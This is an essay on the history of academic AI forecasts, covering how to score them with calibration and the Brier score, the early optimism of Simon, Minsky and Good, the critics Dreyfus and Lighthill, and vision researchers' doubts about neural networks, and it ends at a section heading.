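# Academic forecasts of artificial intelligence: where they failed, and whether research conservatism is to blame

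## What counts as a failed forecast, and the two explanations under test

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. They have published forecasts of the field's progress since the 1950s. Several founders, many of whom worked at universities, were too optimistic in expecting machines to match people within a generation. Later researchers often underestimated progress. Many computer vision specialists did not foresee that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, would overtake their own methods around 2012. After 2021, language models, the neural networks that produce text, improved at mathematics and programming much faster than most researchers had thought likely.

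One common explanation of the later errors is that research institutions make their members too cautious. A related claim is that company founders see technology more clearly than professors do. Testing either claim requires knowing which forecasts failed, and many well-known forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong.

A forecast is too early if it names a date that passes before the event happens. It is too late if it puts the event later than it happened, or gives a low probability that the event will happen by a certain date and it does. A miss of either kind doesn't by itself show that the forecaster reasoned badly, because events that were reasonably given a low probability sometimes happen.

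### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A scorable forecast has an event, a date, a probability and a resolution rule. The forecaster fixes this rule beforehand, and it determines how to judge whether the event occurred. "Machines will soon reason" has none of these parts, whereas "There is a 30% chance that by the end of next year some system will answer 90% of this test correctly, according to the table the test's makers publish" has all four. AI forecasters often use such tests, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.

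Older forecasts seldom meet the standard. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a search for past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and concludes that it is hard to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to check, such as a 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and we can't judge whether it came true because nobody settled at the time whether a chess program would count, or a machine that could pass IQ tests and do nothing else.

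Forecasters also usually left out how confident they were, which makes their judgment hard to assess. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is a good judge of uncertainty if they gave each one a 50% chance, and a poor one if they gave each 90%. A good record also means little if the predictions were easy, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Muehlhauser therefore wants a baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated non-specialists or a trend extrapolation, which extends a measured past rate of change into the future. An expert who cannot beat a simple extrapolation has not shown much expertise in forecasting, even if they know their subject well.

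Researchers who give dates in answer to the same question may be forecasting different events. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes two researchers who were asked about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson instead considered when machines would be able to do around 80% of human jobs. A short questionnaire would have recorded their dates as forecasts of the same event.

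### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. But calibration alone is a weak standard. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be rainy.

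The usual remedy is a score that also rewards telling one occasion from another. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took the difference between each probability and the outcome, squared it and averaged the squares. With p for the probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and N for the number of forecasts, the modern form for yes-or-no events is

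Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own scale ran from 0 to 2. Halving his figures gives the modern ones.) Three forecasters who gave one event 10%, 50% and 90% would fare like this:

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
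|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Brier's example covered ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so they contained information beyond the average frequency of rain.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability b but announces s, the expected score is b(1 − s)² + (1 − b)s², which simplifies to (s − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term doesn't depend on s, and the first is zero only when s equals b, so announcing b gives the best expected score. If a professor thinks a breakthrough has a 30% chance but announces 10% to sound sober, the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. A founder with the same belief who tells investors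 90% can expect 0.57. These penalties apply only when someone scores the forecasts. Hardly anyone scores forecasts in grant proposals or press interviews, so in those settings the professor and the founder respond to other incentives.

The best-known attempt to score experts' forecasts comes from politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began running forecasting tournaments in the 1980s and published the results in 2005. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience, barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes 33%. They did beat undergraduates, but they forecast no better within their own specialty than outside it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said their main fault was overconfidence,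 since events to which they gave 90% happened about 70% of the time. From 2011 an American intelligence research agency funded much larger tournaments, which produced the superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier scored tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Muehlhauser points out that most questions in Tetlock's part of that project ran for one to six months, so success on them is weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. Later work was more favourable to specialists. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on changes of national borders. Whether domain experts, people who work in the field that a question is about,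 forecast better than outsiders seems to depend on the question, so the results from politics can't settle whether they do so for AI.

### One miss, and several misses with one cause

The 10% forecaster in the table above looks bad when the event happens, but a single event proves little. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and a forecaster who never saw one happen would be giving probabilities that were too high. A longer record can provide stronger evidence. If someone gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events and at least five occur, it is reasonable to conclude that the forecaster was badly off, because correct probabilities would produce such a result only about once in 600 tries.

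That calculation assumes the ten events are unrelated. If a single technical advance with a 10% chance would bring about all ten, then all ten happen one time in ten, and the ten misses should be counted as one.

Errors in AI forecasts are often related, because one advance can raise scores on several benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, writing in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describe a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran with superforecasters in mid-2021. The contestants predicted the best scores in June 2022 on two benchmarks. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13% and the best system reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. The MATH miss counts against them, since they had thought any score above 20% extremely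 unlikely. The MMLU miss adds less evidence than it appears to, because the same general advance in language models raised both scores. Likewise, someone who was optimistic about language models in 2021 and predicted a dozen benchmarks better than others did may have made only one good judgement.

### Why lists of missed deadlines mislead

Popular histories of AI tend to include a list of confident predictions that did not come true. Such a list will make experts seem to predict advances too early, almost regardless of what experts as a group believed.

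Part of the reason is that when an event has not happened yet, every forecast of it that has come due was too early, and none can be too late until the event happens. Forecasts of "never", or of a date a century away, cannot yet be counted as failures. A historian can find errors in both directions only for events that have already happened.

The rest concerns who publishes predictions and which ones others record. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several such biases. People who expect AI within ten years have a reason to write books about it, and publishers have a reason to want them. An author writing about the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if she expects it before then, but probably won't if she expects it in 2080. People who collect predictions then add errors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029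 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. A dataset of AI predictions listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but left out Kapor's opposing prediction. It also included several estimates of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors had kept the "70 years" answers and dropped those of "much later" and "never".

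The surviving statements also come from few people. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality about human-level AI by 2018. But Muehlhauser (2016) could attribute about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

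Surveys are less prone to this distortion because they question everyone in a group. AI Impacts compared survey answers with public statements and found that the median survey answer was later by less than a decade, which it calls a very rough estimate. Correcting for a bias of that size would not make the founders of AI cautious forecasters, but the bias is large enough to mislead anyone who compares optimists' public statements from one period with a survey from another.

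### Capability and deployment

Some apparent failures come from scoring a forecast against the wrong event. Capability is what a system can do in a test, and deployment is its use at scale in ordinary work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds a third stage, in which the technology measurably changes the economy or national security. RAND, a policy research organisation, published the report, which language models largely drafted and staff checked. Long gaps can separate these stages. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the gap for AI may be shorter, but there is still a gap.

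Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast economic effects. A forecast of general human-level AI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on employment until 2045 could both turn out right. So if a researcher said in 2020 that machines would not replace programmers by 2026, a system that passes a programming test does not by itself make that forecast a failure. A benchmark score is also not enough to show that a founder was right to promise that AI would do most office work by a certain year.

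### What research conservatism predicts

Research conservatism is the tendency of research institutions to favour established methods and cautious claims in review, funding, hiring and training. Reviewers who built their careers on one method judge proposals for another, and doctoral students learn the methods their supervisors know. A young researcher who makes a bold prediction and is wrong may suffer professionally, while a cautious colleague's mistake goes unnoticed.

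If research conservatism explains the errors, academics should predict advances later than they happen. The simplest version of this explanation does not easily account for the 1960s, when academics made many of the forecasts that were too early. A defender can answer that the field was new then and had no establishment to protect. Muehlhauser found in a 2016 study that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, which fits the explanation. But he attributes this partly to the memory of the earlier failures, and people can learn from failed forecasts without pressure from peer review or hiring committees.

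If research conservatism is to blame, academics' forecasts should be later than those of outsiders who had the same information. If superforecasters, investors and journalists all missed the same advance by the same margin, the cause lies outside universities. One possible cause, which Tetlock suggests in the Wharton interview, is that people in general expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Cotra and Piper concluded that both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated language models in 2022 and 2023, which on its face suggests a shared error.

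If research conservatism is to blame, the errors should also be largest for unfashionable methods, because reviewers and hiring committees hold those back. Neural networks were unfashionable before 2012, but by 2021 they were the field's standard method. Conservatism therefore poorly explains why researchers after 2021 underestimated language models, which were built with methods they used themselves.

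A rival hypothesis predicts the opposite, that experts are on average too optimistic, because people who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to choose a career in it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues for this and puts the bias on the scale of decades. Both effects may be present, with optimists more likely to enter the field and institutions then making them more cautious in what they say. If so, the average forecast shows only the net effect, and an average that looks accurate would not prove that either was absent.

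### What the entrepreneurial account predicts

According to the entrepreneurial account, founders and company leaders forecast technology better because of their incentives, private knowledge, control over the outcome or willingness to back unpopular theories. Each advantage would affect the record of forecasts differently. Private knowledge should help most with forecasts about the next year or so, and the advantage should shrink once a laboratory publishes its results. Willingness to back unpopular theories should show up in forecasts made years ahead about methods that others had dismissed. The effect of incentives is harder to identify, because a founder who has staked a company on a forecast has good reason to get it right in private and to exaggerate it in public.

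The account predicts that founders forecast more accurately than academics on the same questions. Testing this requires two corrections, one of which is for survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members whose bets succeeded. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes people who staked their careers on AI about a decade earlier, including a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He thought it was a bad bet at the time and now admits that it paid off enormously. This is some evidence that those people saw something he missed, but it doesn't show how often such bets pay off. If a hundred founders each back a different idea with a one-in-ten chance of success, about ten will seem to have had foresight, and few people will ask the other ninety what they predicted. A fair count has to include everyone who made a forecast at a given time,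 including the founders whose companies closed.

The other correction is for the forecaster's control over the outcome. A chief executive who says the company will release a product by June is announcing a plan as well as making a forecast, and can move money and staff to make it come true. Whole industries can do the same. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a target that manufacturers planned around, and Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's description of it as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Helping to bring about an event may deserve more credit than foreseeing it, but it is a different skill. A founder's forecast of a competitor's results, or of how quickly hospitals will adopt a product, is therefore better evidence of foresight than a forecast of the founder's own next release.

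## The founders of AI expected success too soon, 1957 to 1973

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave a banquet talk to the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, with whom he had recently built one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic. They published the text the following year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they admitted that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems. They believed that heuristics, rules of thumb that save a problem-solver from trying every possibility, would let computers take on less structured problems too. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years.

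### Four predictions for 1967

The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Simon said that a digital computer would be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that logs predictions about AI, puts the strongest programs of 1968 well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the prediction was about thirty years too early. (Deep Blue never held the title, but the condition about the rules seems to allow for that.)

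Simon also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had done so by 1967. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. This fulfills the prediction only if proving a theorem is enough, because a mathematician had posed the problem.

He predicted that critics would accept a computer's musical compositions as having considerable aesthetic value, but he didn't say which critics or how many. In the 1990s the composer David Cope released recordings of his program's imitations of Bach, and listeners disagreed about their worth. A generous judge might say they fulfilled the prediction more than twenty years late.

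In a chapter on Simon, Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote his prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychologists did come to describe memory and attention in terms borrowed from computing, and the loose second half of the prediction might cover much of that work. But even that half did not describe most theories in psychology by 1967, and probably never has.

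All four of Simon's predictions failed for the same reason. He and Newell overestimated the power of heuristic search, and each prediction depended on that estimate.

Some of their colleagues objected straight away. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, wrote a sarcastic *Letter to the Editor* recommending a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted honour as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." Forty years later, a computer scientist asked Simon where the chess prediction came from. Simon (1998) replied that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test and advised him to read the whole article. The predictions were about particular achievements, but in the talk that contained them Simon also said that machines would eventually handle the full range of problems that people think about. He gave no date for this beyond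 "a visible future".

### Dates for general intelligence

In 1960 Simon made a bolder forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read it in context and doubts that Simon meant machines that could replace people altogether. Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

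In context, Simon was cautious about the deployment of machines but not about their capability. Under comparative advantage, people can keep some jobs for reasons of cost even if machines are able to do all of them. But in the famous sentence he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and by 1980 they could not.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made softer claims at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He gave no probability, and the deadline was very distant (he died in 2016). In 1967 he made a firmer claim, writing that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. "Substantially solved" is vague,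 but few people in those years would have said that the problem met any reasonable interpretation of the phrase.

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated his forecasts more usefully, because he gave ranges and revised them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would be doing science for us. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his central date was now sixteen years later than in 1962. Good was still too early, but he had noticed that progress was slower than he had expected.

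The most notorious forecast of the period comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Histories of AI still repeat the quotation, though Minsky denied it at the time and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up".

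There is good reason to believe him. Muehlhauser lists plain errors in Darrach's article, including "Ronald" Turing for Alan Turing and a claim that Shakey, a Stanford Research Institute robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon by itself for months. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen and that many of his quotations were imaginary or out of context. But Minsky's later account of his own views is not solid evidence either. He said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, by which time the early hopes had failed. It is fairest to drop the *Life* quotation from Minsky's record and keep the sentence from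 1967, which he wrote himself.

### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) divided the work of building "a significant part of a visual system" among eleven named people. Its author, Seymour Papert, was a mathematician and Minsky's colleague at MIT. The plan was more sensible than the popular story, in which Minsky told an undergraduate in 1966 to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw. The story may have only one student in it because Gerald Sussman, one of the eleven, coordinated the meetings. Another of the eleven, Leslie Lamport, recalls in *Summer Vision Programs* that he spent the summer writing programs for the project in Lisp.

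Papert wanted the programs to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The work would go in stages:

- In July the system should handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each face having one colour or texture, against a uniform background.
- In August it should first cope with busier surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then with objects like tools and cups.

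The method was to start from surfaces. One program would measure the light at each point through coloured filters, and another would join neighbouring points with similar properties into regions. Further programs would trace each region's boundary and break it into segments. For instance, a cylinder seen at an angle has one face with a smooth convex outline and another bounded by two parallel lines and two curves. A set of rules would identify the object from such a description.

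This was still far too ambitious for one summer. Eight years later, Oscar Firschein and three colleagues at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute reviewed the field in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineering magazine. By then, laboratory systems could identify flat-sided blocks stacked on a table, or find faces in a cluttered room and recognise a small number of them. Researchers were still trying to get a robot to pick out specified objects in an ordinary office. The July goals were roughly what the field could manage by the early 1970s, but recognising cups and tools in everyday surroundings remained a research problem for much longer.

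### Why seeing looked easy

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) offers an explanation that fits the vision project well. Donald Michie, who worked on robots at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out that amateur chess players can tell that grandmaster chess is deep because they have tried to play it and failed. Nobody is an amateur at moving around a room or putting objects together by hand and eye. Everyone has practised these skills for most of their waking life and has long since stopped noticing how they do it, so the tasks seem simple. Michie thought that a spell of robotics research quickly corrected this impression.

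His best example compares the Apollo spacecraft's journey to the Moon with a robot's trip down the road to the tobacconist. The Apollo computer could guide astronauts to the Moon and back with a few equations, because hardly anything unforeseen happens in space. The robot's trip would be much harder to program, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather bad, and nobody can write a routine for every case.

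The founders also chose to work on problems that educated people find hard. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who report that the first people in the field thought great chess playing contained the core of human intellect. A program that played chess or proved theorems therefore seemed to be most of the way to human intelligence, and seeing and walking, which small children and animals can do, seemed to be details for later.

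Early successes also misled them because the problems were small. A program that searches through possibilities can solve a puzzle with a few dozen of them, but the possibilities multiply with each step, and the program soon becomes useless on larger problems. Researchers called this the combinatorial explosion. Michie illustrated it with the problem of whether 31 dominoes can exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A program that tries one arrangement after another will never finish in practice. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour and that every domino covers one black square and one white one, which makes the task impossible. Programmers could give a machine that insight, but could not get it to find such insights for itself, a complaint that Firschein and his colleagues also made in IEEE Spectrum. So when an early program solved a puzzle,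 part of the credit belonged to the person who had set the puzzle up.

The difficulty was particularly bad in vision. People often recognise a part of an object from their impression of the whole, but the programs of the time had to work up from the parts, each of which had many possible interpretations.

### The sceptics

Some well-placed people doubted the optimists from the beginning. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described what computers could not yet do, and McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

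Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the same discussion. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components work together and no single component has an easily described job. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. Within ten or twenty years, he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming but little from simulated nerve cells. He also warned that prophecies are usually too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight, and they show that an expert with the same information as Simon and Minsky could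 reach a different view.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, was the best-known critic. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus argued that early results did not show that the field was on a path to general intelligence. He said that people do not understand a sentence or choose a chess move by applying explicit rules to a list of facts. They have a sense of what matters in the situation, which lets them ignore nearly everything else, and the programs of the 1960s had no equivalent.

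Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report weak, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely answered Dreyfus, and when they did, they often misrepresented him. Dreyfus added to the confusion by often writing that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with explicit symbols and rules. His claims held up well for computers programmed that way, but not for digital computers in general, since the neural networks that later learned to recognise objects ran on them. He also overemphasised the weakness of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost to one that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT.

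A sceptic could be right about the dates and still argue badly. The librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 book against AI relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser objects that Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligent machines but not intelligent brains.

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, had more effect on the field than any of them. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess AI, and he reported in 1973. He divided the subject into automation, computer models of the brain, and the building of robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found value in automation and brain research but considered the robots a failure, and he blamed much of the general disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. His assessment of the previous fifteen years was close to what the researchers themselves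 would soon say, but it was a worse guide to the future. He saw little value in work connecting automation with the study of the brain, yet the neural networks that eventually transformed automation were inspired by the brain.

The British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites. The government restored funding in the 1980s.

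### What ordinary researchers expected

Simon, Minsky and Good chose to publish forecasts with dates. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI papers do not mention how soon human-level machines might arrive, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write about the timing.

The first known survey is from 1972. Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives the counts for the 63 people who answered:

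| Years from 1972 | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is longer than the median in almost every later survey up to 2015, most of which gave 30 to 40 years. The largest group, 26 of the 63 respondents, named no date before 2022. If there was still no machine with adult human-level intelligence in that year, the other 37 were too early.

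The poll has weaknesses. Respondents had only five options, so someone who expected success in 35 years would have had to choose between 20 and 50. Nobody asked how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie said little about the method and that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Michie wrote that there was as yet no objective basis for such predictions.

In a separate study at about the same time, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) began *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* by stating that machines were "still remote" from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. Some collections of forecasts count their paper as a second survey on human-level AI. But AI Impacts found that the paper's table on that question appears to repeat the data from Michie's poll, so there was probably only one such survey.

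What Firschein and his colleagues asked for themselves was when particular products would exist. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then have a chance to revise their own. Forty-one AI experts took part. The dates that the group published in IEEE Spectrum are for prototypes, which is a forecast of capability and not of widespread use. Some of them compare with later events as follows:

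| Product | Expected prototype | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by fingerprint, voice or face | Late 1970s | Police forces were installing automated fingerprint systems in the 1980s; reliable face recognition took until the 2010s |
| Factory robot with hand-eye coordination | About 1980 | Robots with cameras were sorting parts in some factories by the early 1980s |
| Game player that can learn a new game as a person would | By 1980 | In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, though by playing millions of games against itself |
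| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997; Microsoft claimed human-level accuracy on a test of recorded telephone calls in 2016 |

The experts' forecasts were fairly accurate for tasks a machine could do in controlled conditions, such as with a finger pressed on a plate or a part on a conveyor belt. They were about thirty or more years too early for tasks that required a machine to handle open-ended speech or an unfamiliar game. Firschein and his colleagues knew that forecasters tend to "overestimate near-future possibilities" and underestimate the longer term, but this evidently did not correct the dates. They also reported that true experts rated their own expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, which made it hard to give the better-informed answers more weight.

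Ordinary researchers were probably more cautious than the famous names about human-level intelligence. Minsky's "generation" from 1967 would have ended some 20 to 25 years after the poll, but 26 of the 63 respondents put human-level intelligence more than 50 years off. Grace adds that the poll covers far more people than the eleven other pre-1980 predictions in the dataset she used, which were public statements and so likely to give early dates. But the poll came after several disappointments. An American advisory committee had reported in 1966 that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the foreseeable future, and the government had stopped funding the research. The same people might have given earlier dates in 1960, as Good did. Even in 1972, 17 of the 63 expected human-level machines within 20 years. On the narrower question of products, the Delphi panel made the same mistake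 as the founders about language and general learning.

### Optimism inside the universities

Simon, Minsky, Papert and McCarthy worked at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford, which were among the best places in the world to do computer science. Working there didn't stop them from making forecasts that were decades too early, and they suffered little for it. All except Papert won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The doubters held similar posts. Dreyfus also taught at MIT, Lighthill held a chair at Cambridge, and Shannon moved from Bell Labs to MIT. Working in a university therefore doesn't distinguish the people who were too early from those who were about right.

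How they paid for their research may explain more. Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Muehlhauser quotes the remark as a sign of how cautious the field had become by then, but it is also a participant's explanation of why academics had overstated their prospects. People usually give the same reason for exaggeration by company founders, who must persuade investors. One man's recollection cannot show whether Simon and Minsky believed their own dates. Simon, at least, seems to have been sincere, since he made his four predictions to fellow specialists at a dinner and published them where Bellman could attack them.

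## How computer vision researchers misjudged neural networks, 1974 to 2015

Computer vision is the part of AI concerned with extracting useful information from pictures. After the disappointments of the 1960s, its researchers stopped promising that machines would soon see, and many came to expect slow progress. Progress was slow for almost forty years, as they had expected. Then in 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the field's main contest by a margin that surprised most researchers. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s.

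Few vision researchers published forecasts with dates. The surviving record consists mostly of judgements about methods, such as the view that neural networks could not compete with other programs on real photographs. Such a judgement implies that the method is unlikely to succeed soon, though it cannot be scored as a forecast. It also influences what people study, publish and fund.

### The *Perceptrons* controversy

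Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After each wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. The *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see and be conscious of its own existence.

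Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked the approach in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple tasks, unless it has units that examine the whole picture at once. The best-known example is answering "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b, and the perceptron answers "yes" when the total weight of the inputs that are on is greater than a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer should be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

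A second layer solves the problem. One unit in the middle can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can subtract the second from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the middle units. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their intuitive judgement the extension to several layers would be "sterile", and that someone should find out whether they were right. Their theorems, which covered only one layer, still hold, but their judgement about several layers turned out to be wrong.

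In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned the usual story that the proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* put an end to neural networks. Many researchers took the proofs to show more than they did. Minsky and Papert also belonged to a rival group that wrote programs with explicit symbols and rules, and that group was already gaining money and students. Olazaran concluded that the controversy ended for social as well as technical reasons.

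Minsky and Papert had been too optimistic about their own approach in the 1960s, and they were too pessimistic about a competing one. Their record makes it harder to describe academics as simply too bold or too cautious.

### Two revivals that disappointed

In his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos described a way to train neural networks with several layers, but few people noticed. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method, now called backpropagation. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that the algorithm starts at the output and moves backwards through the layers, calculating how a change in each weight would affect the error. It then changes every weight slightly and repeats the process for a very large number of examples.

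Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Banks used his networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but convolutional networks had fallen out of favour by the middle of the decade, according to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). Support vector machines, a newer method with a tidier mathematical theory, worked better on many problems. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at the main neural-network conference. A statistician who writes for StatsChat (2015) remembers teachers who thought neural networks "probably wouldn't amount to all that much".

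Those teachers had evidence, because although backpropagation worked on a variety of tasks, networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, proved very hard to train. Many researchers concluded that the method was at fault. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) call that conclusion incorrect in a new prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their paper on the winning network of 2012. In their view, deep networks only needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. The sceptics had seen two waves of enthusiasm end in disappointment, and could not easily tell a method that would never work from one that needed a computer thousands of times faster.

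### Features designed by hand

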